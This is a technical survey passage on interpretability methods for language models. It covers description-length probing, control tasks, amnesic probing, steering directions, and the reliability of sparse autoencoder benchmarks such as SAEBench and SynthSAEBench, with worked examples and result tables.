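Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it in one number. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations but only Alice has the labels, and ask how many bits she must send so that Bob can reconstruct every label. If they shared a probe, a label to which it assigned probability p would take −log₂ p bits, so good predictions would make the message short. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message length must also account for the probe.

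The online code does this without sending the probe's weights:

1. Alice sends a first small block of labels without using a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next, larger block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

Suppose Alice sends eight labels from two classes in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 2 bits. With representation A, the probe trained on those two labels assigns a probability of 0.8 to each correct label in the second block, and the retrained probe assigns 0.95 to each correct label in the third. With representation B, the probe has learned nothing after two labels but matches the probe for A by the third block.

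| Representation | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 | 4 × 0.07 = 0.30 | 2.9 bits |
| B | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 0.07 = 0.30 | 4.3 bits |

The final probes are equally good, but B has a longer code because its probe needed more examples. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, so a more complicated probe makes the code longer. The two codes gave similar results.

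They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the kind of probe that had shown low selectivity. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context. Code lengths are given in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Online code, real task | Online code, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
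| Layer 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, since only the real ones depend on context. The code for the random tags is still much longer, because the probe must be trained on most words before it can predict their tags. With the variational code, the difference also appears in the size of the probe, since the training method removes unnecessary neurons. On the first layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 neurons in its hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

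Description length also ranks the layers differently for parts of speech. Probe selectivity was higher on the second layer, but the code for the real task is shorter on the first. The rankings differ because selectivity subtracts the control task's result. The gap between the code lengths for the control and real tasks is 419 on the first layer and 602 on the second, so a score based on that gap would also favour the second layer.

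Voita and Titov tested ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. On layer 0, control accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 97.2% and was higher than real accuracy in eight of the ten. The real code on that layer stayed between 163 and 173. The control code was always longer, but it varied from 275 to 438, so the size of the gap depended on the setting. The first layer had a shorter real code than the second in every setting.

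Description length also depends on dataset size. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows that adding data can reverse a ranking of representations. Suppose one representation copies a two-class label but is wrong 10% of the time. Encoding each label then takes about 0.47 bits, however many examples the probe has seen. A second representation doesn't help the probe predict the first 1,000 labels, which take 1 bit each, but lets it predict every later label perfectly. The noisy copy has the shorter code for 1,000 labels (470 bits against 1,000) but the longer code for 10,000 labels (4,700 bits against 1,000).

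Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target and counting only the bits above it, which they call surplus description length. With a target of 0.1 bits per label, the second representation has a surplus of 900 bits. The noisy copy never reaches the target, so its surplus grows without limit. The researcher has to decide what counts as solving the task, but the score no longer depends on the size of the dataset.

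*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) derives worst-case limits on how far sampling error in a finite dataset can push a score from its ideal value. The limit for a difference between real and control tasks is twice the limit for one probe, because both probes contribute errors. The limit for the online code grows with the ratio of the dataset's size to the first block's, which was 1,000 in Voita and Titov's experiments. Typical errors are probably much smaller, though. Over five random seeds, description length always separated ELMo's layers clearly, whereas the accuracy ranking of the first two layers changed.

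### What the control task subtracts

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same mathematics as Pimentel and colleagues to defend control tasks. They write a probe's cross-entropy as:

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

The KL divergence measures the probe's own error, so cross-entropy can be low because the representation contains a lot of information about the labels or because the probe has learned the task well. Hewitt and Liang had drawn this distinction, and Pimentel and colleagues had rejected it.

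The same formula applies to the control task, with random labels C in place of T. Subtracting one from the other gives:

control − real = I(T; R) − I(C; R) + [H(C) − H(T)] + [KL of control probe − KL of real probe]

Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the random labels C are independent of the representation R, which makes I(C; R) zero. The entropies H(C) and H(T) don't depend on the probe. If both probes also fit their tasks about equally well, the gap measures I(T; R) up to a constant.

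Suppose the real and random labels each have an entropy of 3 bits, the representation contains 2.5 bits about the real labels, and each probe has a penalty of 0.1 bits. The real cross-entropy is 3 − 2.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 bits. If the random labels are independent of the representation, the control cross-entropy is 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 bits. The gap is then 3.1 − 0.6 = 2.5 bits, which equals the mutual information between the real labels and the representation. But if the representation identifies each word, and the word determines its random label, then I(C; R) is 3 bits. The control cross-entropy falls to 0.1 bits, and the gap is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 bits.

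Hewitt and Liang's control task is much closer to the second case. The researchers randomly assign a tag to each distinct word once, and the probe is trained and tested on that same assignment, so the word determines the tag. If the tags were independent of the representation, no probe could do better than always guessing the most common tag, yet probes on ELMo reached 93% accuracy.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) provide a more direct test in *Probing via Prompting*. They had GPT-2 itself name a word's part of speech instead of training a separate classifier to do it. They left its weights unchanged and trained only a prefix, a set of vectors that is placed before the text and acts like an instruction. They compared this method with ordinary probes on both the trained GPT-2 and a copy with random weights.

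| Method | Real task, trained model | Control task, trained model | Control task, random model | Probe selectivity, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 7.66% | 19.80 |
| MLP probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 45.71% | 24.43 |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 35.76% | 40.81 |

As measured by the control task, prompting is the least selective method. On the random model, however, its accuracy is barely above the 6.58% from always guessing the most common tag, so the prefix seems to learn very little on its own. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

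The fall from 74% to 8% exaggerates this dependence. Prompting needs a working language model to carry out the instruction, and the MLP still reached 46% on the random model, so that model preserves a good deal of information about word identity. The ordinary probes give cleaner evidence because they are the same classifiers in both columns. Their control accuracy fell by 24 and 13 points. With ELMo, control accuracy was instead higher on the untrained network, which kept ELMo's trained word vectors.

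Control tasks are therefore safer for comparing probes than for comparing representations. If two probes use the same representation, the information terms in the formula are the same for both, and only the penalties differ. The information terms can also differ when the comparison is between two layers or two models.

Zhu and Rudzicz also argue that control tasks and the fastText type of baseline, which replaces the representation instead of the labels, are equivalent if the randomisation is perfect. They report that the two criteria "highly agree" across more than 10,000 probe settings, although the rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16. Correlations between accuracy-based and entropy-based versions of the same criterion were similar, but such low values are weak evidence that the two criteria would select the same probes.

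### Removing a property

Neither description length nor mutual information shows whether the network uses what a probe finds. Amnesic probing tests this by removing a property from the representation and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the property by training a linear probe for it, removing the directions the probe relied on, and repeating this on what was left until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common label.

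Removing a direction of length 1 means subtracting the activation's component along it. In the earlier example with activations (2, 1) and weights (0.6, 0.8), the direction's activation was 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6), where the direction's activation is 0.

Elazar and colleagues removed six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it could still predict the words of a text. As one control, they removed the same number of random directions. As another, they restored the property's correct labels and retrained the output layer, to test whether the loss of that property could explain the damage. They call this control "selectivity", a third meaning of the word, so it appears in the table as "labels restored". Before any removal, BERT's accuracy was 94%, because its input included the word it had to predict.

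| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Basic parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
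| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

There is good evidence that BERT uses information about parts of speech. Removing this information did far more damage than removing random directions, and restoring the labels repaired the damage. The damage also makes linguistic sense. In a version of the test that hid the word from BERT, removing basic parts of speech reduced its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

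By contrast, probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing them did not lower accuracy. When the word was hidden, however, removing them lowered accuracy slightly more than removing random directions did, so BERT may use them a little in that setting.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the damage from removing that property. They compared only six properties, so the result can't rule out a moderate relationship.

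The method can remove too much. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions for dependency labels destroys nearly all the information in them. Removing random directions instead was almost as harmful, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 74%. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal. Elazar and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that dependency information is important for word prediction. Removing fewer directions can still remove information that merely correlates with the property, such as a word's position in the sentence.

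Removal can also take out too little, because linear probes find only linear information and later layers may rebuild the property from what remains. When the researchers removed basic parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of their accuracy, to within 6 to 13 points of normal. A removal that changes nothing is therefore hard to interpret, as with ablation.

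### Steering with probe directions

Steering is another test of use. Researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs and see whether its output changes as expected. They often reuse a probe's direction, but the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering the output.

Suppose texts with and without a concept differ on average by 2 in each of two neurons. The neurons also vary independently for other reasons, with variances of 4 and 1. The best linear probe divides each difference by that neuron's variance, so it gives the noisier first neuron a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 2. Steering along the probe's direction therefore moves the second neuron four times as far as the first, although real texts with the concept differ equally in both.

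In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared a range of directions between the best probe and the difference of averages. They tested models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families and adjusted the strength of each direction so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. The best probes had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. But for truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference of averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well. In 59 of 60 cases in a wider test across layers, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of averages than the best probe was.

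A weak steering effect is poor evidence that a model does not use a concept, because steering along the direction of a less accurate probe may have a larger effect. In the SAE study by Tiwari and colleagues, the truth probe's weights identified many more of the latents that the model uses when they were combined with statistics on how the latents activate.

Other recent results are mixed:

- *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that a direction which distinguishes two languages also reliably changes the language in which a model writes. Removing it doesn't completely erase the information about the language, so other directions must carry some of it too.
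- *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested relations between broader and narrower concepts. They were linearly decodable in all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions had only a weak influence on the words it predicted.
- *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether a gain or loss has been realised or exists only on paper, which can affect how much risk people take. A linear direction in Gemma distinguished the two cases on new prompts, but steering with it did not reliably change the model's bets.

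Steering and removal can also give conflicting results. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, only about 5 points better than always guessing the more common type. None of 29 ways of steering with linear directions reliably corrected them. Yet erasing the signal lowered the model's accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions raised it by 0.3 points. Liu attributes this to the signal sharing directions with computations the model needs to answer questions. If so, the damage from erasing it doesn't show that the model uses the error signal itself.

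Steering may also fail because of where researchers intervene. In *Stories in Space* (2026), adding a probe's direction at a single layer did not change the model's behaviour. Probes on later layers showed that the change disappeared within a few layers, which the researchers attribute to self-repair in the model. When they steered a range of layers with the probe directions, the effect lasted to the output.

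## Benchmark scores for sparse autoencoders tested on known features

Researchers who design a new kind of SAE have to show that it is better than existing ones, but they can't check its latents against the features a language model really uses, because nobody knows what those are. They have mostly reported how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations with a given number of active latents, which is weak evidence of quality. An SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation vector its own latent and reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, without helping anyone understand the network. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) use this extreme case in *SAEBench* to argue for a wider range of tests. They scored more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, and SAEBench has become the standard benchmark for new designs.

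### What SAEBench measures

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes. For each concept, the benchmark finds the latents whose average activations differ most between texts with and without it. It then trains a probe on only one, two or five of these latents and measures its accuracy on new texts. If one latent is enough, a person studying the SAE can find the concept in that latent. The original version has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets.

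A later variant called sae-probes uses 113 datasets that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to test whether probes on SAE latents beat ordinary probes on raw activations. For each task, they used validation data to choose the most promising method, both with and without SAE probes among the options. SAE probes were chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test result. They also didn't help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. A high sparse probing score therefore suggests that an SAE concentrates concepts in few latents, but not that it detects them better than a plain probe would.

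Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether someone can delete one concept without damaging another. In one of its tasks, the concepts are gender and profession:

1. Train a probe to distinguish professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses. The probe can rely on profession, gender or both.
2. Find the latents most closely associated with gender and set them to zero.
3. Measure the probe's accuracy on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

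The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

If the biased probe gets 60% on the balanced set and an unbiased one gets 95%, the gap is 35 points. If the deletion raises the biased probe to 74%, it closes 14 of those points, so the score is 14/35 = 0.40.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) applies the same idea to several classes at once. The benchmark trains one probe per class, sets the most relevant latents for one class to zero, and compares the damage:

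TPP = drop in accuracy for the targeted class − average drop for the other classes

If deleting the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and that of the other professions' probes by 3 on average, the score is 0.17. The SAEBench paper's formula uses changes in accuracy instead of drops, which would make this score −0.17, but the published scores are positive.

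SCR and TPP delete latents rather than amplifying them because amplification would be too easy a test. Changing a few important latents can alter a model's behaviour even if many others carry the same concept. Deletion removes the concept completely only if it includes every latent that carries it.

SAEBench measures automated interpretation with a version of the detection test by Paulo and colleagues. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, a language model judges whether each of 14 texts activates the latent. Four of the texts come from the latent's activating examples and ten are random. If none of the random texts activates the latent, a judge that always answers "inactive" will be right 71% of the time, so a score of 0.80 is only about 9 percentage points above that baseline.

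RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one fact about something without changing the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of copying part of a model's representation of Tokyo into its representation of Paris. If that part encodes only the continent, the model should now place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. The cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The disentangle score is the average of the two. An intervention that does nothing has a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, so its disentangle score is 0.5.

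SAEs often rank differently on these scores. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must also reconstruct the activations on their own, scored highest on five of the eight measures, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than some other SAEs. Larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretation but lowered SCR for most designs. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one number because the weights would be arbitrary.

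### Planting the features

In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) score SAEs without using a language model as a judge, by measuring how differently latents respond to pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. They checked this score against SAEBench's automated interpretation score. Across 48 SAEs, the rank correlation was 0.55, or 0.71 after they added a penalty for the number of active latents. They chose the size of the penalty to maximise agreement on the same SAEs, so 0.71 is probably somewhat optimistic. They call the SAEBench score "ground truth", but it is only a stand-in for quality, and two scores can agree because they share a flaw.

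Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, instead replace the language model with a generator whose features they know. The generator has 16,384 directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap slightly. It produces each activation vector in four steps:

1. It decides which features fire. The most common has a 40% chance and the rarest 0.05%, and weak correlations make some features more likely to fire together.
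2. It draws a strength for each feature that fires.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of the same parent can fire at a time, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both.
4. It multiplies each active direction by its strength and adds the results, plus a constant.

About 34 features are active in an average sample. The SAE receives only the sums and has to recover the directions. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of SAEs for real language models.

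Two truth scores measure how well the sparse autoencoder recovers the known features. Matched cosine similarity is the average similarity between latents and true directions, with each latent paired with a different direction so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The F1 of firing is the average, over all latents, of each latent's F1 score as a detector of the feature it matches best.

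| Latent | Similarity to feature 1 | Similarity to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Pairing latent A with feature 1 and latent B with feature 2 gives a total cosine similarity of 0.8. The opposite pairing gives a higher total, 1.2, so the matched cosine similarity is 1.2/2 = 0.60. For F1, both latents can be assigned to feature 1, the best match for each. Suppose feature 1 fires in 100 samples. Latent A fires in 120 samples, including 90 of those 100, so its F1 is 180/220 = 0.82. Latent B fires in 50, including 40 of the 100, so its F1 is 80/150 = 0.53. The average is 0.68, although neither latent is assigned to feature 2. The F1 score can therefore fail to detect duplicated latents. Matched cosine similarity does not depend on when the latents fire.

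The best SAE design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, whereas supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The probes had the advantage of being trained on the labels, but their scores show that the activations contained the information needed to detect these features.

The experiment also confirms that good reconstruction can be misleading. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, had the best reconstruction but poor truth scores. When the same features were represented in fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations even better, but both truth scores fell. The SAEs had apparently learned to exploit accidental overlap between the features' directions.

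### Five reruns on the same SAE

Chanin, who worked on both benchmarks, then used the synthetic features to test the SAEBench scores themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, sets five requirements for a good score:

- It rises with the SAE's true quality wherever the truth is known.
- It improves as the SAE trains.
- It stays about the same when someone repeats the test with a different random seed.
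- It separates different SAEs by clearly more than its own fluctuations.
- It ranks SAEs the same way under settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

For the third requirement, he ran each test five times on one SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Since the SAE never changed, any differences in score came from the test. The table gives the variation as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that would be significant at the 95% level. This gap is about 3.9 standard deviations, because both scores are noisy and five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

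| Score | Variation | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.2% | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.2% | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.2% | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.5% | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 1.2% | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL cause | 2.8% | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
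| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 4.4% | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 6.2% | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 23% | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

With only 10 latents deleted, TPP's standard deviation was 39% of its mean, because the mean was just 0.025. These percentages make scores with a high baseline look more stable than they are. If guessing gives 0.5, one-latent sparse probing is only 0.222 above chance, and its standard deviation is 4% of that margin, about the same as SCR's percentage.

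RAVEL's disentangle score varied by only 0.001, but the two scores it averages, cause and isolation, each varied by nearly 0.02. A run that scored higher on one must therefore have scored lower on the other by almost the same amount. The automated interpretation score is stable partly because it averages over 1,000 latents. Van der Ben and colleagues found that such averages can hold steady while the scores of individual latents change a lot.

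### Scores during training

To test the second requirement, Chanin trained four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, a simpler design that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch. Most scores rose as training went on, but SCR and TPP often fell. TPP declined for all four SAEs when measured with 50 or more latents deleted, and both scores declined clearly with 500 deleted.

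The results for 500 deleted latents are not decisive, because Karvonen and colleagues had warned that the usual differences between designs do not hold at that setting, and they focused on 20. But SCR also declined for both BatchTopK SAEs with 10 and 20 latents deleted. In the worst case with 10, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the training after warm-up, far more than the variation between reruns. A researcher who relied on SCR might conclude that training was making the SAE worse. TPP did better at small settings, rising for all four SAEs with 10 latents deleted and for three of them with 20.

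### Telling similar SAEs apart

New designs usually differ only slightly from old ones, so Chanin also compared four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many of the nested dictionaries each training step used. He trained each variant from three random seeds and divided the variance of every score into differences between variants, differences between seeds, and fluctuations during training. In simulations with pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 20% in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials.

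Only seven of 34 measures passed this mark. Four were basic measures, such as reconstruction error and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL disentangle. For nine of the 34 measures, each seed produced a different winner. That is fewer than the roughly 13 measures (about 38%) expected if winners were chosen at random from the four variants.

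Flaws in the scores might not fully explain why they failed to separate the four variants. Nobody knows whether the variants differ in quality, and a good score should not separate equally good SAEs. The method also counts any steady improvement during training as fluctuation, which lowers the variants' share. Still, researchers use SAEBench to judge small differences like these, and the variant that scored best in a single run would often not have scored best with another seed.

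Chanin also checked whether the scores agreed with one another. He excluded scores that fluctuated more than they differed between SAEs, then averaged the rank correlation over all pairs of the remaining scores. The average was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs and 0.08 for the four similar ones. Among the similar SAEs, sparse probing with one latent had a correlation of −0.4 with sparse probing with ten, although the two are versions of the same test. The individual correlations mean little because each compares rankings of only four SAEs. The difference between the two averages is more informative, and suggests that the benchmark can identify large differences in quality but not small ones.

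### Comparing the scores with the truth

To compare the scores with known answers, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. He then built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A probing task, for example, might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether two features are firing together.

Because the SAEs had 4,096 latents, he assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. He used tasks about the rarer features as a negative control, since a better SAE should have no particular advantage on them. The table gives each score's rank correlation with matched cosine similarity. The three settings are 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and 10, 100 and 500 deleted latents for the other tests.

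| Score | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single rare features (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

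Sparse probing did best. It tracked matched cosine similarity better than the F1 of firing did, probably because a probe can set its own threshold and so tolerates latents that fire too often, which F1 penalises. However, it reaches a ceiling. With 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 on single common features, although their matched cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also has an advantage here because its tasks test for the planted features themselves. Real probing tasks test for human concepts, which may not correspond to a model's features. The tasks that use combinations of features are an attempt to imitate this mismatch.

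TPP tracked the truth better on the control features than on the ones the SAEs should have learned. It was also negatively correlated with the F1 of firing on common features at all three settings. SCR with 10 deleted latents failed a simpler check, though it looks acceptable in the table. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true directions and firings of the 4,096 common features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the test always deletes ten latents, but the unwanted concept occupies only one or two in a perfect SAE, so the others may be ones the probe needs.

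The synthetic and real tests give conflicting results about which settings are bad. TPP with 500 deleted latents correlates with the ground truth on synthetic data but declines as real SAEs train. With 10 deleted, it rises during training but does not correlate with matched cosine similarity. No SCR or TPP setting in the table passes both tests, and Chanin recommends abandoning both scores. He considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six scores he tested, which he attributes to its larger number of datasets and more careful probe training.

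### Broken SAEs

Chanin's degraded controls complicate this recommendation. He made two broken versions of a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In one, he shuffled the directions among the latents, so each latent still fired on the same inputs but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. In the other, he replaced the weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold to keep the same number of active latents.

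| Score | Trained SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the directions ruins the SAE as a description of the network, but it didn't change the first three scores, which depend only on when latents fire. The other three dropped, although TPP's drop is hard to distinguish from noise because its standard deviation for the trained SAE was 0.029. So SCR can detect a defect that sae-probes can't, even though it is a poor way to rank working SAEs. RAVEL can also detect the defect, and was among the more stable scores.

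Even the random version scores 0.694 on automated interpretation, close to the 0.71 that a judge could get by always answering "inactive". Its RAVEL score of 0.29 is below the 0.5 that doing nothing would score, presumably because SAEBench inserts the SAE's reconstruction into the model without correcting its errors, and a broken reconstruction disrupts every attribute.

### Limits of the synthetic test

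Automated interpretation and RAVEL can't be part of the synthetic comparison, because automated interpretation needs text for a language model to read and RAVEL needs a language model with facts to change. These two scores can't be checked against a known answer, so their good results on the other tests show only that they are fairly stable and improve with training.

Real features may also differ from planted ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a single direction, which may be false for some concepts, and they had to guess the number of features, the strength of the correlations and the shape of the hierarchy. These guesses affect the results. In three variants of the generator with different firing rates or strengths, SCR's correlation with matched cosine similarity ranged from −0.10 to 0.90, though the exact values are unreliable because each variant had only five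 trained SAEs. In two of the variants, sparse probing's correlation on the rare control features rose to about 0.7, so the clean control result in the main experiment depends on how often those features fire.

A score's failure on synthetic data is more informative than its success. If a score can't identify the better SAE when the features are simple directions, it is unlikely to do so in a language model. Even if it can, it may still fail on features that nobody thought to simulate.

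### Interpretability and steering

Another test of an interpretability score is whether it predicts something useful. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared the SAEs' automated interpretation scores with how well their latents steer the model. To test steering, they strengthened one latent while the model followed an instruction. A language model then gave the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, adherence to the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0.

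Kendall's rank correlation between the interpretability of SAEs and their usefulness for steering was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, against 50% by chance. Sparsity may explain part of this correlation. Among SAEs with about the same number of active latents, the average correlation was only 0.165, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, with about 50 active latents, and slightly negative for those with 520 or more.

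Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, which roughly doubled the average steering score. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from this selection was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. They present this as evidence that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears for the best steering latents, but the correlation uses each SAE's percentage gain rather than its steering score after selection. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.20 has the same percentage gain as one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40, although the second still scores twice as high.

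The weak correlation of 0.298 may also understate the real relationship, because noise in either score lowers the measured correlation. Before selection, the average steering scores were between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, which leaves little room for differences between SAEs. In Chanin's comparison of four very different SAEs, the automated interpretation scores differed between SAEs by less than twice as much as they fluctuated during training.

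## Scores obtained from random and untrained models

Researchers can check an interpretability score by applying it to a network that has learned nothing. If a high score is evidence of learned structure, the score should fall when random numbers replace the trained weights. Control tasks rely on similar reasoning, as do Klotz and colleagues when they subtract an untrained SAE's score from a trained one's. Several popular scores fall much less than one might expect.

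### The dead salmon

In a well-known example from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found spots in the brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If researchers test 10,000 spots that contain only noise and accept any result with p < 0.05, about 500 will pass.

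*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for an analysis of a neural network that still produces an explanation when the network is known to lack the relevant mechanism. In one example, some components of the activations in a BERT model with random weights correlated significantly with the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for multiple tests removes this result, but not effects that are far above chance and still no larger than those in a random network.

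The paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. An interpretability method uses limited data to choose from a set of possible explanations, such as all linear probes or all subsets of a network's components. Researchers should therefore state which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations they considered and how they measure error. They should also report their uncertainty and test the result against alternatives, such as random networks:

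p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + all random networks tested)

If one of 99 random networks scores at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is 2/100 = 0.02. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each:

- **Sentiment:** Probes on every layer of BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
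- **Parts of speech:** Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.
- **Geography:** Probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Its embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, already gave an R² of about 0.45 (1 would be perfect). Random layers on top of them lowered this to 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly.

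A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, because the input contains it and random layers can pass it on. The result also depends on what the researchers randomise. The geography test kept the trained embeddings, so it measured only what the later layers add.

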